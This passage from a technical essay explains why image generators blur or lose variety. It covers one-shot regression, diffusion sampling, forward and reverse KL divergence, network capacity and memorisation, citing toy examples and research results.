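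Zhang and colleagues also had to turn the predicted probabilities into one picture. Taking the mean colour at each pixel gave a sepia tone, and taking the most likely colour gave vivid but patchy results, such as red splotches on a bus. They compromised by sharpening the probabilities before taking the mean. The patches appear because the network predicts each pixel's odds separately, so neighbouring pixels can end up with mismatched colours. An autoregressive model avoids this by conditioning each token on the ones already generated.

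*Learning Representations for Automatic Colorization* (2016) also replaced regression with predicted probabilities, because regression works badly when several colours are plausible. *Real-Time User-Guided Image Colorization with Learned Deep Priors* (2017) reported that giving extra weight to rare colours could make pictures too colourful. Its network used the Huber loss, which treats small errors like squared error and large ones like absolute error, so distant alternatives affect the prediction less than they would under squared error.

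Current generators still use one-shot prediction in the decoder that turns the latent representation into pixels. According to the essay *Generative modelling in latent space*, developers usually train the decoder on a pixel error together with a feature-based loss and an adversarial loss, because the pixel error is largely insensitive to fine detail. Ledig and colleagues used a similar combination for upscaling.

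### Why diffusion is different

A one-shot network returns the posterior mean as its finished picture, while a diffusion sampler uses it only to set the direction of each step and recomputes it after moving.

In the cat example, let the noisy pixel be x = y + σε, where y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, ε is random noise with a variance of 1, and σ is the noise level. Given x, the two clean values have probabilities proportional to exp(−(x − 1)²/2σ²) and exp(−(x + 1)²/2σ²). Cancelling the common factors leaves e^(x/σ²) and e^(−x/σ²), so the posterior mean is

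D(x) = (e^(x/σ²) − e^(−x/σ²)) / (e^(x/σ²) + e^(−x/σ²)) = tanh(x/σ²).

This is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. It is nearly flat when the noise is heavy and nearly a step when the noise is light. *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (2023) gives the general formula for a finite collection of pictures. The ideal prediction is an average of all the pictures, weighted towards those closest to the noisy one.

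At σ = 10, a noisy value of 10 gives a prediction of tanh(0.1), or about 0.10. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, point out that, with a standard choice of noise schedule, one step from any noise level to zero simply returns the denoiser's prediction. A sampler that jumped straight to the end would therefore return an almost mid-grey pixel, just as a one-shot network does. A step to a lower noise level σ′ moves only part of the way:

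x′ = (σ′/σ) x + (1 − σ′/σ) D(x).

The table follows two starting values as the sampler halves the noise at each step.

| Noise level σ | Prediction, starting from x = 10 | Prediction, starting from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.625 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 0.3125 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Both predictions begin near grey and end at white, but the one that starts nearer to zero takes longer. Negative starts mirror these paths and end at black (−1). Positive and negative starts are equally common, so half the finished pixels are white and half are black.

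The 60/40 split also comes out correctly. The ideal denoiser becomes tanh(x/σ² + 0.203), where 0.203 is half the logarithm of 0.6/0.4. Under very heavy noise it predicts 0.2, the same light grey that minimises squared error in a one-shot prediction. If the steps are small enough, paths from different starting values never cross, so the highest 60% of starting values end at +1 and the lowest 40% at −1. At σ = 10 the dividing line is at about x = −2.3. A pixel that starts at −3 gets a first prediction of 0.17, on the white side of grey, but still ends up black.

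A single mean of 0.2 could describe a 60/40 mixture of white and black cats, or a world in which every cat is light grey. The denoiser is different because it gives a whole curve of means, one for each noisy value, at every noise level. Those curves are enough to recover the distribution. Karras and colleagues use the identity

∇ log p(x; σ) = (D(x) − x) / σ²,

where p(x; σ) is the density of the noisy data. The left side is the direction in which that density rises fastest. The gap between the posterior mean and the noisy picture therefore tells the sampler exactly how the density slopes. If a sampler follows these slopes without numerical error, it turns a sample of the data at one noise level into a sample at any lower level, and at zero noise it has a sample of the clean data. Squared error is a suitable loss for this purpose because its minimiser is the quantity that the sampler needs.

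Measurements confirm that an exact denoiser also starts near the mean. *Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics with Respect to Data Geometries and Denoisers* (2024) compared a trained denoiser with the ideal one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, from 10,000 random starts. For the first four steps, both predicted almost exactly the mean of the whole collection, with a relative error below about 1%.

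*The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (Ambrogioni, 2023) uses the +1/−1 example to study when a sampler stops heading for the average. Under heavy noise, the denoiser returns only 0 unchanged, and the steps pull x toward 0. Once σ falls below 1, two more such values appear and move toward −1 and +1, while small departures from 0 begin to grow. Ambrogioni compares this to a magnet settling on one direction as it cools.

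Some samplers add fresh noise at every step, so the starting value doesn't determine the result. *Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem* (2026) describes how, under heavy noise, the current state of such a process carries almost no information about the final result. The process settles into a class or a coarse feature only as the noise falls.

In *Inversion by Direct Iteration*, Delbracio and Milanfar (2023) directly tested the effect of the number of steps on picture restoration. They trained networks to repair blurred, shrunken and heavily compressed pictures, then ran the same trained networks with different numbers of steps. They reasoned that a badly damaged picture has many plausible originals, while only a few pictures are plausible as a slightly less damaged version of it. In a toy example with four possible points, one-step regression landed between the points,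 while repeated steps always ended on one of them. With real photographs, one step gave the lowest pixel error and several steps gave more realistic texture. Neither capacity nor the loss can explain this difference, because the trained networks were the same. The networks were trained on absolute error, which also shows that squared error isn't the only loss that produces one-step blur.

When Delbracio and Milanfar enlarged small pictures without adding any noise to the input, the results stayed blurry even with repeated steps. Adding a small amount of noise fixed the problem. The cat example shows one way the blur can persist. If a pixel starts at exactly 0, its prediction is tanh(0) = 0 at every noise level, so it stays grey unless something random moves it away from 0.

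### The missing variance

The amount of variety that a posterior mean leaves out has an exact formula. Let D be the posterior mean of a clean value Y given the noisy value X, and let μ be the overall mean. Then Y − μ = (Y − D) + (D − μ). For any given X, the first part averages to zero and the second is fixed, so the cross term again vanishes when both sides are squared and averaged. What remains is

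Var(Y) = Var(D) + E[Var(Y | X)].

The predictions vary less than the data. The difference in variance is exactly the average posterior variance, which measures the uncertainty that remains about the clean value once the noisy one is known. Backour and colleagues give the same identity for images, with covariance matrices in place of variances. They propose that guidance makes up for the missing variance in samplers that take a limited number of steps.

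In the even black-and-white case, the data have a variance of 1, and the posterior variance is 1 − tanh²(x/σ²). At σ = 10, the predictions have a variance of only about 0.01, so a sampler that jumped from there to the final output would lose 99% of the variance. At σ = 1, the variance of the predictions is about 0.55. As σ approaches zero, the clean value can be determined from the noisy one, so the posterior variance goes to zero and the predictions vary as much as the data. Early predictions therefore vary too little, but this affects the finished picture only if the sampler stops while the clean value is still uncertain.

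The loss comes from using the mean as the answer. Backour and colleagues describe an idealised sampler that moves toward a random draw from the posterior rather than its mean. For a noisy value of 10 at σ = 10, this sampler would draw white with probability 0.55 and black with probability 0.45. Over many noisy values, a single such step would reproduce the data exactly. The sampler is unrealistic for pictures, because drawing a complete picture from the posterior is as hard as the original problem.

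### How averaging can return

If the denoiser is exact and the sampler takes enough steps from a random start, squared error doesn't cause a diffusion model to average cats into grey ones or to generate too few black ones. Averaging can return only if the sampler takes too few steps or the denoiser is inexact.

The table of predictions shows the effect of taking too few steps. A sampler that started from x = 1 and jumped to zero noise after its fifth prediction would return 0.31, a shade of grey that no cat has. Karras and colleagues found that paths are nearly straight under very heavy and very light noise but bend sharply in a narrow range between, where large steps cause the most error. For their simplest sampler, the error in one step scales with the square of the step's size, so taking more, smaller steps reduces the total error.

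Trained models also deteriorate when the sampler takes few steps. Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, generated CIFAR-10 pictures with a common deterministic sampler and found that FID worsened from 19.79 with ten steps to 44.61 with five and 109.37 with three. They reasoned that steps spent near the average, before the sample moves toward a particular image, are mostly wasted. Starting the three-step sampler later, at a lower noise level, reduced its FID to 42.31 without any change to the network. They report that the late start also increased the variety of generated faces, for example in race. The FID scores alone do not show how much of the deterioration was due to averaging.

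An inexact denoiser is harder to recognise, because its errors can take several forms. Karras and colleagues noticed that pictures gradually lost detail if the sampler added and removed too much noise. They saw this with every trained network they tried, but not with exact denoisers calculated from the data. They suspect that trained networks remove slightly too much noise because training on squared error can be expected to pull any denoiser toward the mean. If so, the loss influences the finished picture only because the network fails to reach the minimum of that loss. Delbracio and Milanfar similarly found that their results began to deteriorate after a very large number of steps, which would not be expected with an exact denoiser.

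An error in the denoiser can also narrow the range of pictures without blurring any of them. Suppose the true split is 60% white cats and 40% black, but the network behaves at every noise level as if it were 70/30. Under very heavy noise it predicts 0.4 instead of 0.2, which raises its average squared error there from 0.96 to 1.00. Under light noise its predictions are almost identical to the correct ones, because the noisy pixel already shows which colour the cat is. With enough steps, this network draws 70% white cats and 30% black ones. A lack of capacity, too little training or a skewed set of training pictures could cause such an error.

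## What happens when a model is too simple for its data

If a model lacks the capacity to match its training data, some mismatch will remain however long it trains. The training objective determines which kind of mismatch gives the lowest loss, and so whether the model fills the gaps between modes or drops some modes.

### Forward and reverse KL

Let p(x) be the probability of a picture x in the data, and q(x) its probability under the model. The two divergences are

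forward KL: KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)),

reverse KL: KL(Q‖P) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)),

with integrals in place of the sums when x is continuous. Both are zero when the model matches the data exactly and positive otherwise.

The table compares three models of a world where 60% of cats are white, 40% are black and none are grey.

| What the model draws | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 60% white, 40% black | 0 | 0 |
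| 100% white | infinite | 0.51 |
| 30% white, 20% black, 50% grey | 0.69 | infinite |

The model that draws only white cats gives black cats a probability of zero, so p/q is infinite for 40% of the data and the model's forward KL is infinite. Its reverse KL is only ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, because reverse KL averages only over cats that the model draws. The model with grey cats gives every real cat half its proper probability, so its forward KL is ln 2, or 0.69. Its reverse KL is infinite because it draws grey cats, which never appear in the data.

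*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, proves a general version of the 0.51 result. If the modes don't overlap and the model can hold only one of them, the reverse KL is −ln π, where π is the share of the data in the mode it keeps. The reverse KL is therefore lowest when the model keeps the most common mode, and the missing modes add no further penalty.

Developers usually minimise forward KL through maximum likelihood training, which means choosing the parameters that make the training data as probable as possible. Splitting the logarithm gives KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) ln p(x) − Σ p(x) ln q(x). The first sum doesn't depend on the model, so minimising forward KL is the same as maximising the average of ln q(x) over the data. Autoregressive generators do this one token at a time with a cross-entropy loss. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how such a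 model must give some probability to every sequence in its training data, because giving any of them zero would make the penalty infinite.

### One bell curve for two clusters

Suppose half of the data come from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean −3, and half from one with mean 3, both with variance 1. The model is a single Gaussian, and training can adjust only its mean and variance.

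Under forward KL, training minimises the average of −ln q(x) over the data, which is

½ ln(2πv) + E[(x − m)²] / 2v.

The best m is the overall mean of the data, 0, because it has the lowest mean squared distance from them. The best v is that mean squared distance, 10, which is the variance within each cluster, 1, plus the squared distance from each cluster's center to 0, 3² = 9. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of example to contrast the two divergences.

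Under reverse KL, the best single curve lies very close to one of the clusters.

| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Samples between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 10) | 0.46 | 0.94 | 25% |
| N(3, 1) | 8.31 | 0.69 | 2% |
| Both clusters, half each | 0 | 0 | 2% |

The forward KL solution puts roughly eleven times as many samples between −1 and 1 as the data have, since only about 2% of the data lie in that gap. It also puts 11% of its samples beyond −5 or 5, where the data again have about 2%. The reverse KL solution avoids both errors but never produces samples from the other cluster.

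A model with two bell curves can match the data exactly, so both divergences have the same minimum. In this example, therefore, averaging occurs only when the model is too simple and the objective favours covering. In practice, training may miss the minimum. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) reports that reverse KL often ends with a few modes even when the model could represent more, because the optimisation works poorly.

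The blur of one-shot networks is a special case of the same problem. If the variance v is fixed, −ln q(x) is the squared distance from x to m, divided by 2v, plus a constant. Training on squared error is therefore the same as using maximum likelihood to fit one bell curve of fixed width, centred on the network's output. More layers would let the centre depend on the input in a more complicated way, but each input would still have only one centre. The model is too simple in the form of its distribution, which adding parameters doesn't change.

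### How a diffusion model can fail in the same way

A diffusion model can produce distributions far more complicated than a bell curve, but only if its denoiser is good enough. Suppose the denoiser can only multiply the noisy value by a number that may differ at each noise level σ. For the two clusters, the multiplier with the lowest squared error is 10/(10 + σ²). Multiplying by this number is also the ideal way to denoise data from N(0, 10). The sampler gets all its information about the data from the denoiser, so it will produce N(0, 10), with a quarter of the samples near the middle, however many steps it takes.

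The ideal denoiser for the two clusters is

D(x) = (x + 3σ² tanh(3x/(1 + σ²))) / (1 + σ²),

which contains the same S-shaped curve as the cat example. A network that can represent this curve will recover both clusters from the same squared-error loss. One that makes the curve too gentle would be expected to leave some samples in the gap.

Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, proved a general connection between denoising errors and forward KL. For noise added as in the cat example, their result becomes

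KL(P‖Q) ≤ ∫ E‖D_θ(x) − D(x)‖² / σ³ dσ + a small term,

where D_θ is the trained denoiser and D is the ideal one. The small term measures the mismatch between the sampler's starting noise and fully noised data. Training cannot compute D, but it doesn't need to, because the squared error against the clean picture differs only by the posterior variance, which the network can't change. Minimising the usual loss with a weight of 1/σ³ at each noise level therefore lowers an upper limit on forward KL.

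The result holds for samplers that add fresh noise at every step. For deterministic samplers, Lu, Zheng and colleagues proved that matching these slopes is not enough to maximise likelihood (*Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching*, 2022). *FlowCPO* (2026) bounds the forward KL divergence for flow matching by the product of the square root of the training loss and the mismatch between the slopes of the data and model densities. According to *Improving Flow Matching by Aligning Flow Divergence* (2026), controlling the KL divergence efficiently in flow matching is still an open problem.

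Developers also rarely use the weights required for likelihood training. Those weights are proportional to 1/σ³, where σ is the noise level, so an error of a given size counts eight times as much each time the noise level halves, which strongly emphasizes fine detail. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, showed that the common diffusion losses differ only in how they weight the noise levels. If the weight, measured relative to the likelihood weight, never falls as the noise increases, the loss is equivalent to a standard bound on likelihood for training pictures with added noise. Flow matching meets this condition. Noise prediction with the popular cosine schedule does not, because its relative weight peaks where picture and noise are equally strong and falls as the noise increases further.

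The loss weights wouldn't matter for a network with unlimited capacity, since the posterior mean is the best prediction at every noise level. A limited network can't match it at every level, and the weights influence which levels it predicts more accurately. Song and colleagues varied both the loss weights and the depth of the network. The table gives their FID scores on CIFAR-10 (lower is better).

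| Network | Original weights | Likelihood weights |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.98 | 6.03 |
| Deeper | 3.09 | 5.34 |

The likelihood weights improved likelihood. With the baseline network, storing a picture without loss took 2.95 bits per colour value, down from 3.16. But FID became worse, and the deeper network reversed only a third of that change. On a version of ImageNet with small pictures, the extra depth hardly changed FID under either set of weights. Song and colleagues saw no obvious difference in visual quality, so the change in FID may matter little to a viewer.

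Training objectives connected to likelihood don't always worsen FID. When Kingma and Gao replaced the cosine weights with weights that meet their condition and kept the same network design, FID on ImageNet improved from 1.85 to 1.68. In the opinion paper *Several questions of visual generation in 2024*, Gu (2024) suggests that the task is hardest at medium noise levels and that networks learn the likelihood least accurately there. Gu also notes that the weights used for Stable Diffusion 3 do not fully follow the likelihood principle.

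### Change the objective or raise the capacity

Researchers argued about how to respond to this problem before diffusion models became popular. Huszár (2015) concluded in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that developers should not use maximum likelihood if they want realistic samples. Maximum likelihood training minimizes forward KL, which makes a model that is too simple cover everything in the data, even if it also produces things that never occur there.

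Huszár's alternative starts from a viewer who looks at one sample at a time and judges it by how surprising it is. If the viewer knows the real distribution P, the average surprise over the model's samples is −E[ln p(x)]. Minimising this alone would make the model repeat the single most likely picture, so Huszár adds a reward for variety, the entropy of the model's distribution Q, which makes the full objective reverse KL.

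Reverse KL can't be calculated directly from a finite set of pictures, as Huszár acknowledges, because it requires the probability of each generated picture in the real world. The paper therefore proposes a compromise. With a mixture M = wP + (1 − w)Q, the objective is

w KL(P‖M) + (1 − w) KL(Q‖M).

This behaves like forward KL when w is close to 0 and like reverse KL when w is close to 1. Standard adversarial training roughly corresponds to w = ½, and Huszár suggests that this is why it produces sharp pictures.

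Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of several and found the same contrast. Maximum likelihood spread the curve over regions without data, while the objective with w = ½ fitted one mode well and missed other parts of the data. They also showed that likelihood is a poor guide to sample quality. If we mix a good model with pure noise, so that 99% of the samples are noise, the mixture still gives every picture at least 1% of its original probability. Its log-likelihood therefore falls by at most ln 100, or about 4.61, whereas differences in log-likelihood between models can run into the thousands even for 32-by-32-pixel pictures.

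This inequality holds whatever the second source draws. If it drew only dramatic sunsets, the mixture would produce sunsets at least 99% of the time and lose at most 4.61 nats of log-likelihood. Forward KL is infinite when a model drops a mode completely, but the penalty for making a mode very rare can be small. A good likelihood score is therefore weak evidence of variety. This doesn't explain why a generator would become so narrow, because a network would still reduce its loss by learning the right proportions.

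Li and Malik (2018), in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, replied that Huszár's trade-off between coverage and realism exists only when capacity is fixed. They argued that researchers should increase capacity and continue to maximise likelihood, so that the model can cover every mode without filling the gaps. They also pointed out that reverse KL behaves badly on finite data, because it is infinite if the model can produce anything outside the training set. Strictly minimising it would therefore prevent the model from making new pictures. Developers also have no control over which modes such a model drops, and they can mistake a loss of variety for progress, because a model can improve how its samples look just by giving up the difficult ones.

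To test their position, Li and Malik trained networks by finding the generated picture nearest to each real one and pulling it closer to the real one. Every real picture has a sample pulled toward it, so the method discourages dropped modes. They proved that the method is equivalent to maximum likelihood under certain conditions. For CIFAR-10 they used a network with more capacity than usual because they reasoned that covering every mode requires it. The generated pictures looked fairly diverse and not overly blurry, even though the method uses squared distance between pixels.

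Their numerical evidence for coverage is weaker. On handwritten digits, their model scored 257 on a sample-based estimate of log-likelihood, against 225 for an adversarial network. But Theis and colleagues had already reported that real digits score 243 on this kind of estimate and that a simple clustering model scores 313. Scoring higher than the real digits therefore does not confirm that a model has learned the data.

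The two sides agree that an overly simple model will produce unrealistic samples under maximum likelihood, and that minimizing either divergence recovers the data distribution if the model is flexible enough and has unlimited data. They disagree about whether to change the objective or the model. Large diffusion and autoregressive generators produce sharp pictures with training objectives related to forward KL, which favours Li and Malik. But developers have not relied on capacity alone. For example, *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025) proposes an adversarial alternative to maximum likelihood for such generators, and autoguidance steers a trained network away from the errors of a weaker one.

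A model with limited capacity trained with forward KL should produce samples in the gaps between modes, and possibly more variety than the data contain. The house style is a narrow range of sharp pictures, which looks more like the result of reverse KL. Neither paper predicts that style from limited capacity and forward KL alone.

### The limited-resolution argument

According to the capacity explanation, a network has too few parameters to record every distinction between styles, so unusual styles merge into common ones.

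An image generator can be too small to store its training pictures. Two billion parameters of 16 bits each take up 4 gigabytes, or 4 bytes per picture for a collection of a billion pictures. But a generator doesn't have to store them. Li and Malik note that a model with unlimited capacity would memorise a finite training set under any of these divergences, so limited capacity helps a generator to make something new. Developers also discard some detail on purpose when they compress pictures into a latent space, a process Gu describes as inherently lossy.

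Which distinctions disappear depends on how much each one contributes to the average loss and how much capacity it takes to represent, not on the number of parameters alone. A change to the earlier example shows how a rare style could vanish even under forward KL. Suppose 99% of the data comes from N(−3, 1), the common style, and 1% from N(3, 1), the rare one. The best single bell curve is now N(−2.94, 1.36), nearly the same as the common style but slightly wider. About 1 in 150 data points lies between 2 and 4, but only about 1 in 90,000 of the model's samples does. The model gives the rare style a little probability, as forward KL requires, yet a user would almost never see it.

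This is the best case for the limited-resolution argument, and it depends on two assumptions about rare styles. The first is that they are rare in total as well as individually. If a thousand unusual styles made up half of the data and lay on all sides of the common one, the best-fitting bell curve would be much wider than the common style, and the samples would be more erratic rather than more generic. The second assumption is that each rare style takes up capacity of its own. In the example, the model needs a second bell curve to represent the second cluster. But a neural network can reuse what it has learned about faces, light and brushwork, so a new style may require only a small adjustment. The small add-on that taught Stable Diffusion XL to imitate Dorothea Lange suggests that some styles need little extra capacity.

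A style can also be missing because the training data left it out. *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) notes that a forward KL loss measures fit only in regions where there are samples. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves, for mixtures of bell curves, that training with forward KL on only some of the modes completely removes the others at the optimum, even though the model has enough capacity to represent them all. A developer who filters out amateur snapshots, or fine-tunes a generator only on polished pictures, could therefore narrow its range of styles even if the model has enough capacity.

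Limited resolution also doesn't explain why the remaining pictures would look polished, unless the common training pictures were already polished. A limited network might drop fine texture because texture contributes little to squared error. That could explain smooth skin and the low level of detail that Goree measured in Midjourney's pictures, but it would not explain dramatic lighting or beautiful people.

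If limited resolution is the cause, the missing styles should return in a rough order as networks grow. Fairly common styles, and those that share most of their features with common ones, should return first, and rare styles with little in common with the rest last.

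## Experiments that vary capacity

A diffusion model that reached the lowest possible squared error on a finite set of training pictures would generate only those pictures, so it has to miss that minimum to make anything new. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore not the cure for generic pictures that it should be if limited capacity caused them. Researchers have varied network size, the number of training pictures and the length of training to find out when networks miss the minimum and what their pictures look like when they do.

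### The denoiser that copies its training set

During training, the only clean pictures that could have produced a noisy one are the N pictures in the training set, y₁ to y_N. The posterior mean is therefore a weighted average of them:

D(x) = Σ wᵢ yᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − yⱼ‖²/2σ²),

where ‖x − yᵢ‖² is the squared distance between the noisy picture and a training picture, and σ is the noise level. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, work out the two extremes. As the noise grows without limit, every weight approaches 1/N, and the denoiser returns the average of the whole training set. As the noise shrinks to zero, the nearest training picture takes all the weight.

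In the example of the black and white cats, an exact denoiser made the sampler draw only black and white cats, which was correct because no other cats existed. But a real training set is only a sample from a much larger range of possible photographs. An exact denoiser for that sample makes the sampler draw only the N training pictures, each with probability 1/N. Mixtures of several pictures appear only as intermediate predictions and disappear as the noise falls.

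One picture usually gets nearly all the weight even when the noise is so strong that a viewer would see only static. For example, two colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels have 3,072 colour values each. If they differ by 0.5 at every value, on a scale from −1 to 1, the squared distance between them is 3,072 × 0.25 = 768. If x is the first picture plus noise with σ = 5, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first picture's weight to the second's is typically 768/(2 × 25), or about 15.4. The first picture then has almost five million times the weight of the second, even though the noise at each value is ten times as large as the difference between the pictures.

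A generator that reached the lowest possible squared error on its training set would copy that set, and so would have exactly the same variety. Reaching this minimum therefore cannot create a house style that the training pictures lack. Both the capacity explanation and the training-objective explanation have to rest on how trained networks differ from a generator that reaches it.

These departures are consistent across networks. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) point out in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* that separately trained networks often turn the same starting noise into nearly identical pictures, across different architectures and even when the networks learn from non-overlapping parts of a dataset. Such close agreement would be surprising if each network simply lost whatever it had no room for.

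Niedoba and colleagues imitate trained networks without using a network to generate the picture. They apply the weighted average separately to each region of the picture, giving the most weight to training pictures that match the noisy one in that region. Neighbouring regions can then follow different training pictures, which produces a new combination. Earlier versions of this method used regions with hard edges. When Niedoba and colleagues let the importance of each pixel vary smoothly and fitted it to a trained network, the imitation came closer to real diffusion models on three collections of small pictures. Trained networks therefore seem to depart from copying partly because they work locally, a tendency Quanta Magazine also described.

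### When networks start to copy

In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) built an artificial setting where they could measure capacity exactly. They drew N samples from a mixture of K bell curves, then trained denoisers that could represent a mixture of M bell curves. A denoiser has enough capacity for the true distribution when M = K, and enough to store every sample as a separate, infinitely narrow bell curve when M = N.

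Buchanan and colleagues compared the training losses of two ideal denoisers. One bases its predictions on the true distribution, and the other bases them on M stored samples out of the N in the training set. The second denoiser's extra loss is roughly proportional to 1 − M/N, the share of samples it has not stored, so it falls as M grows. The first denoiser's extra loss doesn't depend on M. Above some value of M, the second denoiser has the lower training loss, and Buchanan and colleagues predicted that trained denoisers would switch to copying training samples at that value.

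The trained denoisers did switch abruptly. The researchers counted a generated sample as a copy if it was at least three times closer to its nearest training sample than to the second nearest. At least half of the samples were copies once M reached about 0.8N. The researchers chose the noise-level weights by fitting them to some training runs, then tested the rule on others. The theory itself therefore predicts that the switching point rises in proportion to N, but it does not predict the figure of 0.8.

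For 200 samples from 12 bell curves, this rule puts the switch at about 160 components, so a denoiser could have many times the capacity the distribution requires and still produce new samples. Buchanan and colleagues saw a similar switch with simple pictures of clothes in random colours. But in both cases the denoisers had the same mathematical form as the data, which isn't true of a neural network trained on photographs.

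*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) tested ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 without guidance. The networks had from 3 million to 201 million parameters, and the training sets had from 2,048 to 16,384 pictures. One run used about 92 million parameters and 2,048 pictures, or roughly 45,000 parameters per picture. That network had plenty of capacity to copy its training pictures, and eventually it did, but first it went through a phase of making new ones.

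The training time before copying began grew in proportion to the number of pictures. If the same rule held for a billion pictures, copying would begin after nearly 500,000 times as many steps as it did for 2,048. Marion and Wu conclude that large generators mostly avoid copying because developers stop training long before it would begin. At that scale, a generator may also avoid copying because it is too small to store its training pictures.

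Larger networks started copying sooner, but before that they made better pictures, as measured by how closely the statistics of generated pictures matched those of real ones. Capacity therefore limited quality even in networks that had far more parameters than there were training pictures. More training pictures also improved quality, but they delayed copying. Marion and Wu also improved the best quality by using smaller batches, the groups of pictures that a network processes between adjustments, and by making each adjustment larger. Some of a trained network's shortfall in quality can therefore come from the training procedure rather than the network's size.

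These results concern quality more than variety. FID and a similar measure were nearly the same whether computed against training pictures or unseen ones, even as the network went from making new pictures to copying its training pictures. A low FID therefore cannot show that a generator has learned to do more than copy its training set.

### Near the training pictures and away from them

A network can match the copying denoiser on some inputs but not others. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* that training uses only noisy versions of the training pictures. In a space with thousands of dimensions, these fill narrow regions around each picture. A sampler that starts from pure noise soon leaves those regions, and the network has to predict from inputs unlike any it was trained on.

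Song and colleagues compared four sizes of SiT, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The larger networks were closer to the copying denoiser near the training pictures but further from it elsewhere. The researchers also added noise to training pictures and had the largest network remove it. The network consistently returned the original picture unless they had gone more than about four-fifths of the way to pure noise. It could copy a training picture when it started close enough to one, although its ordinary samples were new.

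In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to match the copying denoiser for a small set of ImageNet pictures. When the inputs were noisy versions of those pictures, as in normal training, the networks made new pictures. When the inputs also included noisy versions of many other pictures, but the correct answers were still averages of the small set, the networks copied the small set. Both cases used the same architecture and target denoiser. The networks had enough capacity to copy from a wide range of inputs, but normal training did not require them to.

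This result weakens the simple version of the capacity explanation. A larger network can fit its training task better yet match the ideal denoiser less closely on the inputs that determine its finished pictures. Its behaviour on those inputs depends on how it generalises from its training pictures, which the squared error on those pictures barely constrains.

### What underfitting looks like

Underfitting means a network has not learned everything it could from its training data. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, followed the early stages of underfitting in networks trained on faces. Each network learned from a separate, non-overlapping set of 1,024 small grey portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They gave the networks the same starting noise and repeated the comparison across 15 trained models.

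At first, the faces from networks trained on separate pictures grew more alike, until they were nearly identical. The networks had evidently learned what the two sets of training faces had in common. Later, the generated faces diverged, and each network's faces began to resemble its own training pictures. This change began while the error on unseen pictures was still falling. On average, fewer than one generated face in a thousand met the usual test for a copy.

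Garnier-Brun and colleagues found a likely reason by training networks on artificial sequences whose exact structure they knew. The networks learned coarse features first, in much the same way whichever sample of the data they were trained on. They learned fine features later, and this learning depended more on the particular training examples. A portrait from an underfit model could therefore be generic in that it follows the broad pattern of many faces but lacks individual detail. Even then, the model can produce different faces from different starting noise, rather than one default portrait every time.

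Kaiser and Kollmann measured the later part of this process by comparing a denoiser's error on training pictures with its error on unseen ones. The relative gap was

G(σ) = (L_val(σ) − L_train(σ)) / L_train(σ),

where L_val and L_train are the average squared errors on the unseen and training pictures at noise level σ. They found that the gap grew with longer training, larger networks and smaller training sets, and was largest at medium noise levels. During sampling, the predictions of larger networks also became relatively more similar to training pictures than to unseen ones. They did not become less similar to the unseen pictures in absolute terms. Extra capacity made the networks more specific to their data, which fits the idea that small networks lose detail.

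In a simpler test, Kaiser and Kollmann placed training points around a circle and gave the denoiser a controlled error. It behaved as if random noise of size δ had shifted every training point:

D_δ(x, σ) = (δ²x + σ²D(x, √(σ² + δ²))) / (σ² + δ²).

With no error, the sampler returned only the training points. A moderate error filled the gaps between them, and the samples formed a smoother ring. This works for closely spaced points on a circle, but with photographs the same error would produce grainy copies of the training pictures. The errors of real networks must be more structured, perhaps combining regions from different pictures.

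Combining training pictures can also produce flawed images. Song and colleagues describe sampling away from the training pictures as a kind of interpolation between them. Two pictures can have similar pixel values but very different contents, and a mixture of the two may look like neither. Such mixtures would have the mismatched parts that people associate with mode covering.

*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. The researchers studied a mathematical approximation of very wide networks whose internal features hardly change during training. They proved that such a model generates approximately a single bell curve, however complicated the data are, when the number of training examples is comparable to the number of values in each example. This resembles the two-cluster example, where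 an overly simple denoiser could produce only one broad bell curve. For photographs, it would presumably mean blurred, shapeless pictures.

Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues also proved that, in their setting, the training error could fall to zero without the model copying its data. The denoiser matched its training inputs, but its predictions on other inputs became those suited to pure noise. A model with a low training loss can therefore either copy its data or completely fail to reproduce it, depending on how it handles new inputs.

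None of these experiments measured polish or beauty, so they do not directly test the house style. However, faces without individual detail could well look smooth and generic.

### Detail lost in the latent space

The encoder and decoder of a latent-space generator form an autoencoder, which also limits how much detail the images can show. If the decoder cannot reproduce a detail, a larger generator cannot restore it.

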